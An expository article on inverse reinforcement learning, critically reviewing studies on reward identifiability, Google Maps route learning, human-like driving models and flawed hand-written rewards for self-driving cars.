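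Impatience can also make rewards harder to infer. Standard models use a fixed discount factor, which amounts to *exponential* discounting. Much behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If a delay of $d$ steps divides a reward by $1+d$, someone offered 5 points now or 8 points one step later takes the 5, because the 8 is worth only 4. Asked nine steps in advance, the same person prefers to wait for the 8, which is then worth 0.73, while the 5 is worth 0.5. This reversal cannot happen under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that such a person's behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This is worse than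 the ambiguity from reward shaping, which leaves the best policy on the old road unchanged.

### When small errors in the model stay small

Skalse and Abate's 2022 test is pass/fail, so a reward that reverses one close comparison fails it just as a badly wrong reward does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, instead ask how large the error in the reward is, measured as the squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

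Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, like the gap a driver leaves, a model can match real behaviour arbitrarily closely and still infer weights with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose the record contains gaps of 14.2 and 15.7 metres, and the driver's true weights are very different from those the model infers, but he is also unusually fond of exactly those two gaps, to within a fraction of a millimetre. These preferred gaps are such a small share of the possible ones that his overall behaviour hardly changes, yet his weights now explain the record best. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, and it is hard to disagree, since the driver's quirks would have to match whatever the researcher happened to record.

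Their second result gives a guarantee:

$$E\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true weights, $\hat\theta$ is the inferred weights, and $c$ is how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls off as the weights change. The guarantee requires this probability to be *strongly log-concave* in the weights. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues also give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

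For particular biases, the guarantee can be very loose. When someone has false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most $2kR_{\max}/(1-\beta)^2$ times the error in the believed probabilities, where $k$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\beta$ the discount factor. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750. In the gridworld test described below, which uses those values, the squared error in the reward cannot exceed 9 anyway. The experiments are therefore better evidence that errors stay small than the formula is.

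A small error in a belief can also cause a large error in the model's predictions. The tailgater's belief is off by 9 in 100,000. If a crash would lose him 50,000 minutes and each minute counts as one point of reward, a model that assumes his beliefs are correct predicts that he tailgates on 2% of trips, but with his actual belief he does so on 62%. The guarantee doesn't protect a researcher from an error like that. The researcher also can't check the divergence from the record alone, because the divergence compares real behaviour with the model's prediction under the true reward, which is unknown.

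### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues first tested simulated people on three grids of eight by four squares. The goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1 and lava was worth nothing. On 30% of moves, the agent slipped and went in a direction it had not chosen. The algorithm inferred the value of the goal, somewhere between 1 and 4, from agents who either underestimated the chance of slipping or were too short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

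They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some simulated pilots had false beliefs about the power of their sideways thrust, and others had not finished training. The algorithm had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, and the researchers repeated each test on ten samples of that size.

For the human test, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single policy to imitate all ten. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a near-optimal model of the player and gradually blended in the human policy. As the human policy's share increased, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the reward.

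These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. Each had a single number to infer, and Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward fits, which sets aside the problem of reward shaping. They could also build an accurate human model because they knew where the players were trying to land, whereas nobody knows drivers' goals in advance in ordinary traffic.

### People who are still learning what they like

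Several papers from 2026 replace the assumption that the person already acts optimally, or nearly so, with different assumptions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering a taste for thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer has *no regret* in the long run, meaning the average shortfall per choice, compared with always picking the best genre, shrinks towards zero.

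That is enough to find the viewer's favourite genre, but not to learn anything else. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a system that always guesses the genre chosen last has a total shortfall at most 1 larger than the viewer's own. But a viewer who picks thrillers every night has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally, so no number of observed choices can show which is true.

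A stronger assumption is that the viewer's estimates converge to the true rewards and that the viewer follows the exponential formula at every stage, using the current estimates. The logarithms of the observed choice frequencies then give the rewards up to a constant. If the viewer learns fast enough and no option is too rare, the average error shrinks towards zero. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people would not fit even this model perfectly.

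The assumption that people eventually learn the truth is plausible for films, where every choice gives feedback, but much less so for tailgating. Tailgating on 500 trips a year causes one extra crash every 20 years on average, so the driver may never find out that he was wrong about the risk.

### Demonstrators with a declared margin of error

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the researcher to declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible total reward. The method keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator falls short by more than the declared amount.

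They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. The score was how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero is ideal. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the new method's score from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it favours what most demonstrators do, and 19 of the 20 walked past any given portal. When later demonstrators knew more portals, up to all 20, the new method reached 0.002 and maximum-entropy IRL reached 0.330.

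A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators, each competent with only one of five tools, solved arithmetic problems. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL. A reward that gave every answer the same score would have got 50%.

The declared margins must be large enough not to exclude the true reward, and the researchers acknowledge that in practice nobody may know them. The tailgater's driving does not show which margin is right, but the bound on the penalty his reward assigns to a crash depends on it. With a margin of $m$ minutes a trip, the bound is $10{,}000 \times (1+m)$ minutes, so it rises from 10,000 minutes at a margin of zero to 50,000 at a margin of four.

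### Foresight that changes with the situation

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that each person has one fixed reward but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. Their method, an extension of AIRL, trains several policies on the same reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A second model sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. On the highway, the look-ahead depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

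The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows the share of actions each model predicted correctly on street layouts and traffic scenarios it had not been trained on.

| Model | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
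| Mix of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the mix vary with the situation improves prediction by three or four percentage points over fixing it for the episode. Plain copying still predicts better, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision does too. The new planner also hardly changed the preferences inferred for participants. On the highway, its rewards correlated at 0.86 with those from standard AIRL, about as closely as two runs of standard AIRL correlated with each other (0.83). Better prediction here is therefore little evidence that the model captures people's preferences more accurately.

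The inferred depth might still measure something real about a person. On the street, people whose depth varied more reported less anxiety, but the correlation weakened from −0.30 to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for task score. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their depth more when close behind another car (a correlation of 0.42 with the same control), although this measure of depth did not reproduce well between training runs. The researchers suggest a more direct test: putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred depth changes.

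## Route choice: predicting the roads that drivers take

Route choice suits IRL better than most decisions do because researchers have a map of the options, a left turn leads to the same road every time, and satellite positioning records what drivers chose. A navigation app can also use the learned reward to recommend the highest-scoring route to drivers.

### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy method in a taxi study, for which they logged the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. In their model, each of about 300,000 road segments was a state, and each of about 900,000 moves from one segment to the next was an action. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

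The reward had 22 features, which measured the miles a route covers on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. Reaching the destination ends the trip, so the same weights work for every destination.

For each test trip, the models received the start and the destination and had to name the route in between.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched for at least 90% of the distance |
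|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights that score the driven route above all others by a clear margin. The junction-by-junction model applies the exponential formula to each turn separately and values a turn by the best route that follows it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road before forking. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability, whereas the junction-by-junction model splits the probability evenly at the first turn and again at the fork, so the two routes that fork get a quarter each and the third gets half.

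*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same taxi data with more training trips, and added the time of day, live traffic reports and a separate adjustable penalty for every road segment. The model's predicted route matched the driver's for at least 90% of the distance on 61% of test trips, compared with 44% for the fastest route. A model that looked up which turns drivers had usually taken at each junction reached only 30%. Copying past behaviour works badly here because any record of trips covers only a few of the possible combinations of junction and destination, although copying predicted street crossing and overtaking better than learned rewards did.

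The researchers wanted to recommend routes, but they wrote that the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess, so they tested predictions instead. Their case that the routes were good depends on the drivers' experience and local knowledge. The drivers had a median of nine years' experience, though one had only a month, and all had lived in the area for at least 15 years. But a taxi driver whose fare rises with distance may choose a route for reasons a passenger doesn't share.

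There may also be no single best route. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip. No route got more than eight votes under any conditions, and four commercial map services together recommended three different routes. Eleven of the students said they liked exceeding the speed limit, so a reward that described them accurately might well favour roads where they could speed.

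### Scaling up to the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted a reward to a road network with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from the same two weeks. Car trips averaged 9.7 km and 13 minutes. In August 2026 Rawat and Rust still described this work as, to the best of their knowledge, the largest published real-world application of IRL.

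The features of each road segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. A small neural network turned these into a reward. The researchers then added a separate adjustable number for every segment, and these numbers make up nearly all of the final model's 360 million parameters.

A reward needs only one number per road segment, whatever the destination, while a learned policy would need a different instruction at each junction for every possible destination. Google can therefore compute these rewards once, store them, and run a fast search for the highest-reward route whenever someone asks for directions.

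Training takes far more computing. The cheap way to predict drivers' routes is to find the single best one with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and assume that everyone takes it. The maximum-entropy calculation copes better with noisy driving but is slow on a large map. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP):

1. For every junction, use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the value of the best route to the destination.
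2. Run $H$ rounds of the maximum-entropy calculation, starting from those values. Each round extends by one segment the stretch over which the model weighs up all the alternatives.
3. Starting from points along the route that the driver took, choose roads by probability for $H$ segments, then follow the best route to the destination.
4. Compare the result with the roads the driver used and adjust the rewards, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

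In the example with three equally good routes, a horizon of $H=1$ gives the shared first road a probability of one half, as in the junction-by-junction model. With $H=2$, the calculation includes the fork. Two onward routes of reward $r$ have a combined value of $\log(e^r+e^r) = r + \log 2$, which doubles the odds of the shared road and raises its probability to two thirds. An unlimited horizon gives the full maximum-entropy model, and a horizon of zero gives maximum-margin planning.

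### Where the accuracy came from

Barnes and colleagues compared many versions of the model in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo and Syracuse, before training the worldwide model. The table shows the share of car trips for which a model's top route exactly matched the driver's actual route.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
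| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% |
| RHIP, neural network plus a number per segment | 50.3% |
| Junction-by-junction model with the same reward model | 49.9% |
| Full maximum entropy with the same reward model | 50.1% |

The hand-tuned penalties discourage things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Adding a number for each segment raised the match rate by four percentage points, while the choice between the last three methods changed it by less than half a point. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue that their test understates the significance because all the models were tested on the same trips.

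RHIP's practical advantage is speed. With a horizon of ten segments, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan similarly, weighing up nearby alternatives and approximating the rest, but the small difference in accuracy is weak evidence for this.

Compressing the map, mainly by merging segments that have only one exit, made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster. The model consists of separate regional models, which did worse outside their own regions. Drivers' preferences may differ from place to place, but so do errors in the map, and the per-segment numbers reflect both.

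### What improved by 16–24%

Barnes and colleagues report a "16-24% improvement in global route quality", and Rawat and Rust repeat the phrase. The figure measures agreement with what drivers did, because Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, defines the underlying measure as the percentage of travelled routes that exactly match the suggested route.

For cars worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with RHIP, a relative increase of about 16%. The 24% increase is for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, whose match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. Although the announcement calls the improvement global, these results come only from the nine metropolitan areas, because Google had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

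An exact match is a strict test, since a route that differs by one segment counts as a complete miss. Barnes and colleagues also measured overlap, the proportion of segments in either the suggested or the real route that appear in both. Worldwide, average overlap for cars rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. Either many of the newly matched routes were already nearly right, or some of the other suggestions moved further from the routes drivers took.

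These figures all come from recorded trips. Barnes writes that the model provided "intuitive wins" for users in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new system and others the old one. He gives an example of an improved route but no results, and the full study reports no live results either. Neither provides evidence that drivers arrived sooner, had fewer crashes or liked their routes better.

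### Local knowledge, habit and the app's own advice

Google's data marked a road in Nottingham as private property because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour along a narrow road. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The model learned a large positive correction for the gated road and began to recommend it. In Spokane, it learned a negative correction for a road that the map wrongly showed as drivable.

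In both cases drivers knew something about the road that the map did not contain, and following them gave better directions. But the model would have learned the same correction if the Nottingham road really had been private and drivers had trespassed on it every day, because a per-segment number only measures whether drivers use a road more or less than its features predict.

Barnes and colleagues say that travellers trade off hills, safety and scenery as well as time. They list no features for hills, safety or scenery, although the per-segment numbers can capture their effects. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which would exclude many drives that people take for the scenery.

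A driver's route record also looks the same whether the driver has never heard of a quicker bridge or knows it and dislikes it. In an earlier study that Ziebart and colleagues cite, only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the other routes to circumstances and personal preferences, but habit and ignorance could explain some of them.

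Another problem with the Google Maps data is that the trips come from "active navigation mode", so the app was already giving directions. Suppose drivers don't care which of two routes they take, but the app suggests the northern one and 80% of them follow it. A maximum-entropy model fitted to these trips gives the northern route a reward $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, higher than the southern one. The model then recommends the northern route and matches 80% of trips. If the app had suggested the southern route, the model would have learned the opposite preference and matched just as many trips.

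Drivers did not always follow the app. Barnes and colleagues considered a simpler design that would choose among the five or so routes Google Maps already offered, but rejected it partly because the route people drove was often not among them. This limits how much of the agreement can come from drivers following earlier advice, but does not show how much does. Google could estimate that share by sometimes choosing at random which of two nearly equal routes to suggest, and measuring how much the choice changes which route people drive.

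The researchers acknowledge that, although they tried to remove noisy and suboptimal routes, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. Their discussion of limitations doesn't mention the influence of earlier recommendations or a route's effects on anyone other than the driver.

### Costs to residents and other traffic

Suppose each trip on a shortcut through a residential street saves the driver one minute but delays residents and other traffic by two minutes in total. Drivers who care only about their own time will take it. A route planner using a reward that describes these drivers perfectly will recommend it, and each trip will cause a net loss of one minute. More data on the drivers' choices would not help, because the delay to others doesn't affect those choices.

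Something similar happened in 2017 in Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) recounts how navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the town's narrow streets, until residents could not get out of their driveways. IRL is not to blame, since an app that minimises each driver's travel time can cause the same problem. The paper describes the research beyond such anecdotes as sparse and often contradictory.

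Rerouting can also help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic and air pollution in the village of Schattdorf, with different shares of vehicles switching to faster routes. Nitrogen dioxide around homes fell when 5% of vehicles could be rerouted in each six-minute interval, and higher shares made little further difference. This was a single run for one evening, in a village chosen because it has several parallel routes, and a village with only one main road has little to gain.

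The best evidence on other road users comes from a live experiment on Google Maps in ten US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The researchers picked about 100 congested road segments in each city and penalized them in the routing algorithm, so that the app was more likely to suggest alternatives with similar travel times. They alternated between the altered and normal algorithms on consecutive days for six months, which let them measure the effect on all traffic, including drivers who didn't use the app.

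Fewer than 2% of observed trips received a different recommendation. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected segments, including those that took the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%. The gains are small, but they measure an outcome rather than agreement with past drivers. The researchers achieved them by adding to the algorithm a penalty that they had not inferred from drivers' route choices.

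In Atlanta, the change moved traffic from the central highway to more roads, mostly around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh report that these roads kept higher average speeds and lower overall emissions even with more vehicles on them. Their results cover travel times, speeds and estimated emissions, but not whether people living along those roads had more noise or found them harder to cross.

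## Recorded driving: scoring manoeuvres by their likeness to human ones

An app like Google Maps chooses the roads, but a self-driving car also needs to decide how fast to go, how much room to leave and when to change lanes. The part of its software that does this is the motion planner. One common design works by *candidate scoring*:

1. Generate a set of trajectories, each a possible path and speed for the next few seconds.
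2. Predict how the surrounding traffic would respond to each one, and measure its features.
3. Give each trajectory a score with the reward function.
4. Start driving the trajectory with the highest score, and go back to step 1 a moment later.

IRL can supply the weights for step 3. Researchers usually judge these weights by how closely the top-scoring trajectories match what a human driver did in the same situation. This comparison measures resemblance, though readers may mistake it for a measure of good driving.

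### A minute of driving on Highway 101

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses records from NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle movements filmed from above American highways. The records cover 15 minutes of the morning rush on US Highway 101, when nearly 3,000 vehicles drove along a 640-metre stretch near an on-ramp and an off-ramp.

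In this model, a driver imagines a few possible manoeuvres, predicts where each would lead, and picks one with a probability given by the maximum-entropy formula. The candidates combine three lateral choices (stay in lane, move left, move right) with 11 final speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it. This gives at most 33 smooth five-second trajectories. The formula requires a sum over all possible plans, which is impossible to compute for continuous driving, so the model sums over only these candidates.

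The reward is a weighted sum of eight features:

- speed;
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the forward acceleration changes), which together stand for discomfort;
- closeness to the car in front and to the car behind, measured in seconds of travel;
- collisions;
- how much the manoeuvre makes other cars brake.

A simulation supplies the last three kinds of feature for manoeuvres that never happened. Surrounding cars follow their recorded paths by default. If the new trajectory leaves one of them too small a gap, a standard car-following formula takes over and makes it brake, and the cars behind it may then have to brake too.

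Huang and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each of 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes. They cut each drive into 50 five-second clips, fitted the reward's weights to 35 and tested them on the other 15. In one example, a driver who cared more about speed than comfort overtook on the right, and the weights fitted to that driver gave this manoeuvre a probability of nearly 75%.

Their accuracy measure, which they call *human likeness*, is the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest endpoint among the three most probable candidates, so a lower score is better.

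| Model | Average distance on test clips |
|---|---|
| A reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard formulas for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The learned rewards are scored on the best of three guesses, and the other two models on a single guess. Candidates that differ by one step in final speed end 2.5 metres apart, so if the most probable candidate is one step too fast and the second is right, the extra guesses cut the error from about 2.5 metres to almost nothing. The learned rewards might still have the lower error with one guess each, but the table doesn't show by how much.

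The test clips also share footage with the clips used to fit the weights. Each drive lasted only 50 to 70 seconds, and 50 clips of five seconds add up to 250 seconds, so the clips must overlap. On a 60-second drive with evenly spaced clips, each clip shares nearly four of its five seconds with the next. For a test clip from the middle of the drive, there is a 92% chance that the weights were fitted to at least one of its two immediate neighbours. This overlap favours the personal rewards over the shared one, which the researchers fitted to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. A personal reward is also based on only about a minute of driving, so it can't distinguish a driver who likes speed from one who was running late. The obvious way to find out would be to record the same person on another day.

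The simulation replays the recorded paths of surrounding traffic, but a car on the road has to forecast them. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded paths with forecasts, the average distance rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and from 2.68 to 2.72 for the shared one. The personal rewards kept most of their lead, but they depend more on accurate forecasts because most drivers' weights strongly emphasise the gaps to other cars, which can be forecast wrongly.

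### Learned weights against an engineer's

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) compared learned weights with hand-tuned ones on a prototype vehicle at Volkswagen. The vehicle's planner generated about 4,000 candidate manoeuvres in every planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, and scored them on 12 features such as acceleration, distance from the lane centre and difference from a target speed.

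The researchers measured how far the top-scoring candidate was from a human's drive along the same test route. When maximum-entropy IRL adjusted an expert's weights, the average distance fell by 22% on straight sections and 4% on curves. When it started from random weights, the distance fell by 73% and 43%. The researchers conclude that the learned rewards exceed "the level of manual expert tuning".

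The comparison gives the learned rewards two advantages. The expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, while the algorithm learned separate sets for straight and curved roads. The algorithm's training also pulled the weights towards the human's drive, which was the standard used for scoring. An engineer who wanted the car to keep further from the kerb than the human did would have scored worse. The experiment does show that the algorithm can save engineers the tedious job of tuning weights by hand when the goal is to imitate a human. It doesn't cover interaction with other road users, because the team recorded static scenes and switched off object recognition.

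*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) made a similar comparison with the traffic predictions held fixed. Learned weights again came closer to human driving than weights an expert had set by hand. The maximum-entropy method did only slightly better than maximum-margin learning. The choice of algorithm had also made little difference to route prediction.

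### Several rewards for several kinds of driver

If a dataset includes both cautious and aggressive drivers, a single reward learned from it describes an average driver who may not exist. Learning a separate reward for each driver is one solution, but it requires enough data on each of them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, instead learned a distribution of rewards from an unlabelled mixture of drivers.

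The study used 270 trips through two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States, chosen because the drivers interacted little with other traffic. Three features described each trip: how far its speed departed from a target based on the road's curvature, its acceleration and its jerk. One version of the method sorted the trips into three clusters and fitted a reward to each cluster, while a second fitted a reward to each trip. To predict a new driver's movements, the second version found the recorded trips most similar to the driver's behaviour so far and averaged their rewards, giving closer matches more weight.

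On 60 test trips, the position predicted with a single reward was on average 9.91 metres from the driver's real position. Using three clusters reduced this error to 8.67 metres, and the similar-trips version reduced it to 6.46. The last figure probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because it uses 19 similar trips, the number that gave the best result. With simulated drivers, a single similar trip had worked best. The researchers attribute the difference to the real data being noisy and sparse, which makes it risky to rely on one trip.

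They also showed videos to ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving. The students' descriptions of each simulated driver, as someone who kept to a target speed or avoided accelerating, matched the clusters well. In a second test, the students judged which of two simulated cars better mimicked a real one, not which drove better or which they would rather ride in. The new methods did better than the single reward.

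A wider choice of rewards lets a model describe drivers more accurately, including bad ones, which helps a car anticipate an aggressive driver. But choosing the car's own reward from the same distribution requires a reason to prefer the cautious cluster to the aggressive one, and the recorded trips don't provide that reason.

### When a feature is missing

A weight describes how much a driver likes or dislikes a feature only if the model includes everything else the driver cares about. Suppose drivers dislike a hard jolt by 1 point and dislike making the car behind them brake by 2, and in the record the two always happen together. A model that includes the jolt but not the car behind will give the jolt a weight of −3 and fit the record perfectly. Now suppose a ball rolls into the road when nobody is behind. Braking hard would gain 2 points for extra clearance and lose 1 for the jolt, so the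 driver brakes hard. A car using the learned weight subtracts 3 points for the jolt, so it brakes gently.

An earlier experiment suggests how large this effect can be. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) fitted rewards to 100 lane changes on Interstate 80, with and without a feature for courtesy, to find out whether human drivers are considerate. They defined discourtesy as how much worse off a manoeuvre leaves another driver than that driver could otherwise have been. Leaving the other driver better off earns nothing. "Otherwise" could mean that the manoeuvring car was absent, that it did everything it could to help, or that it carried on as before, and the choice can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a courteous car coming from the left of a driver who was turning right gave way under the first two definitions but not under the third.

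The table shows the weights they learned. These are costs, so a larger number means that drivers seem to avoid something more.

| Feature | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Difference from the speed limit, squared | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Rate of steering | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Cost imposed on the other driver | not included | 98,900 |

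The features have different units, so we can't compare one row with another directly. But the speed weight fell to about a hundredth of its former size while the jerk weight rose more than a hundredfold, so the ratio between them changed by a factor of about 12,000. If the weights described what drivers want, the first column would mean that they care a great deal about the speed limit and would put up with a lot of jerk to stay near it. The second column would mean nearly the opposite. There are no margins of error, and some of the shift may have happened because several features rise and fall together during a lane change, so that many combinations of weights fit about equally well, in which case neither column is very reliable.

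Adding a feature is very unlikely to worsen the fit to the training data, so the better evidence for courtesy comes from 53 lane changes outside that data. In those, cars planned with the courtesy feature moved more like the human drivers and left more room for the car behind. Huang and colleagues found something similar on Highway 101. When they removed the feature for making others brake, the average distance rose from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for the personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for the shared one.

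This is good evidence that consideration for others helps predict how people drive, but how considerate a self-driving car should be is a separate question. Sun and colleagues (2018) suggest that designers might set the courtesy weight higher than the human level, especially for a car with no passengers, and warn that a learned model of human drivers "might not be what we want the car to optimize for".

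### A safer gap counts as an error

Driving like a human may be safer, because other drivers have to anticipate what a self-driving car will do. Huang and colleagues argue that overcautious, unnatural decisions could confuse or even endanger those drivers. That seems plausible, though their study doesn't test it. However, a measure of likeness penalises every departure from the recorded driver, including those that make a crash less likely.

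Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second stays one second, or 10 metres, behind the car in front. A planner that widens the gap to two seconds within five seconds ends up 10 metres behind where the driver was. The human-likeness measure counts this as a 10-metre error, twice the average error of a model that assumes a constant speed and uses no information about traffic. If most drivers in a record follow too closely, a planner using the learned weights will too.

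The same goes for speeding, although the Highway 101 recording contains little of it. Drivers took 50 to 70 seconds to cover 640 metres, or only 33 to 46 km/h. A recording from an emptier road would contain more. A reward fitted to drivers who like to exceed the limit, as many of the Pittsburgh students did, would probably give a law-abiding car a lower score.

Another problem is that the recording contains almost no crashes. Even if all 3,000 vehicles drove the full stretch, they covered only 1,920 km in total. If drivers crashed once every 100,000 km, the chance of recording even one crash would be about 2%. The recording therefore shows how people drive when things go well, but very little about which habits lead to crashes.

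Researchers cannot infer how bad a crash is from recordings in which no driver collides. When some of the simulated candidates do collide, the model's expected number of collisions is always too high, so the fitting loop keeps increasing the penalty, and nothing in the data limits it. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, a term that discourages large weights would eventually stop the increase, but the penalty would then depend on how strongly the researchers had set that term. They instead fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand, and explain that this made the model more accurate than learning the weight did.

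A weight of −10 is enough to make collisions very improbable in a model of human choice, but it could be far too lenient as a safety standard. Suppose a driver's weight on speed is 1, so that going from the bottom of the speed scale to the top adds one point to the reward. A planner that maximises expected reward would then accept up to a one-in-ten chance of the worst collision within five seconds in exchange for that point.

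### Hand-written rewards and the parked car

Defenders of learned rewards can reply, with good evidence, that rewards written by experts are no better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications, ten of them in detail, that used hand-written rewards to train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They devised eight checks for flaws in a reward function, and most of the rewards failed the first three.

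The first check is whether the reward function gives points for a style of driving instead of for its results. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Such rules of thumb can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

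For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Everyone would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the calculation was possible scored the crashing car higher.

The third check asks how often a car may crash before the reward function prefers to leave it parked. Take a reward of 1 point for every 1% of the route, a penalty of $P$ for a crash, and 0 for staying parked. A completed trip earns 100 and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns $50 - P$. If $p$ is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

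$$100p + (50 - P)(1 - p) = 0$$

Solving this and counting half a trip's distance for every crash gives

$$\text{distance per crash} = \frac{P}{100} \times \text{length of the trip}$$

If a car earns 100 points for a 10-km trip and loses 100 points for a crash, it can crash once every 10 km and still break even. For the break-even point to be one crash every 100,000 km, the penalty has to be a million points.

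None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated such a driver would. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it shouldn't be held to real-world standards. Designers might also avoid a huge crash penalty because the car would learn to stay parked, since early in training it crashes whenever it moves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

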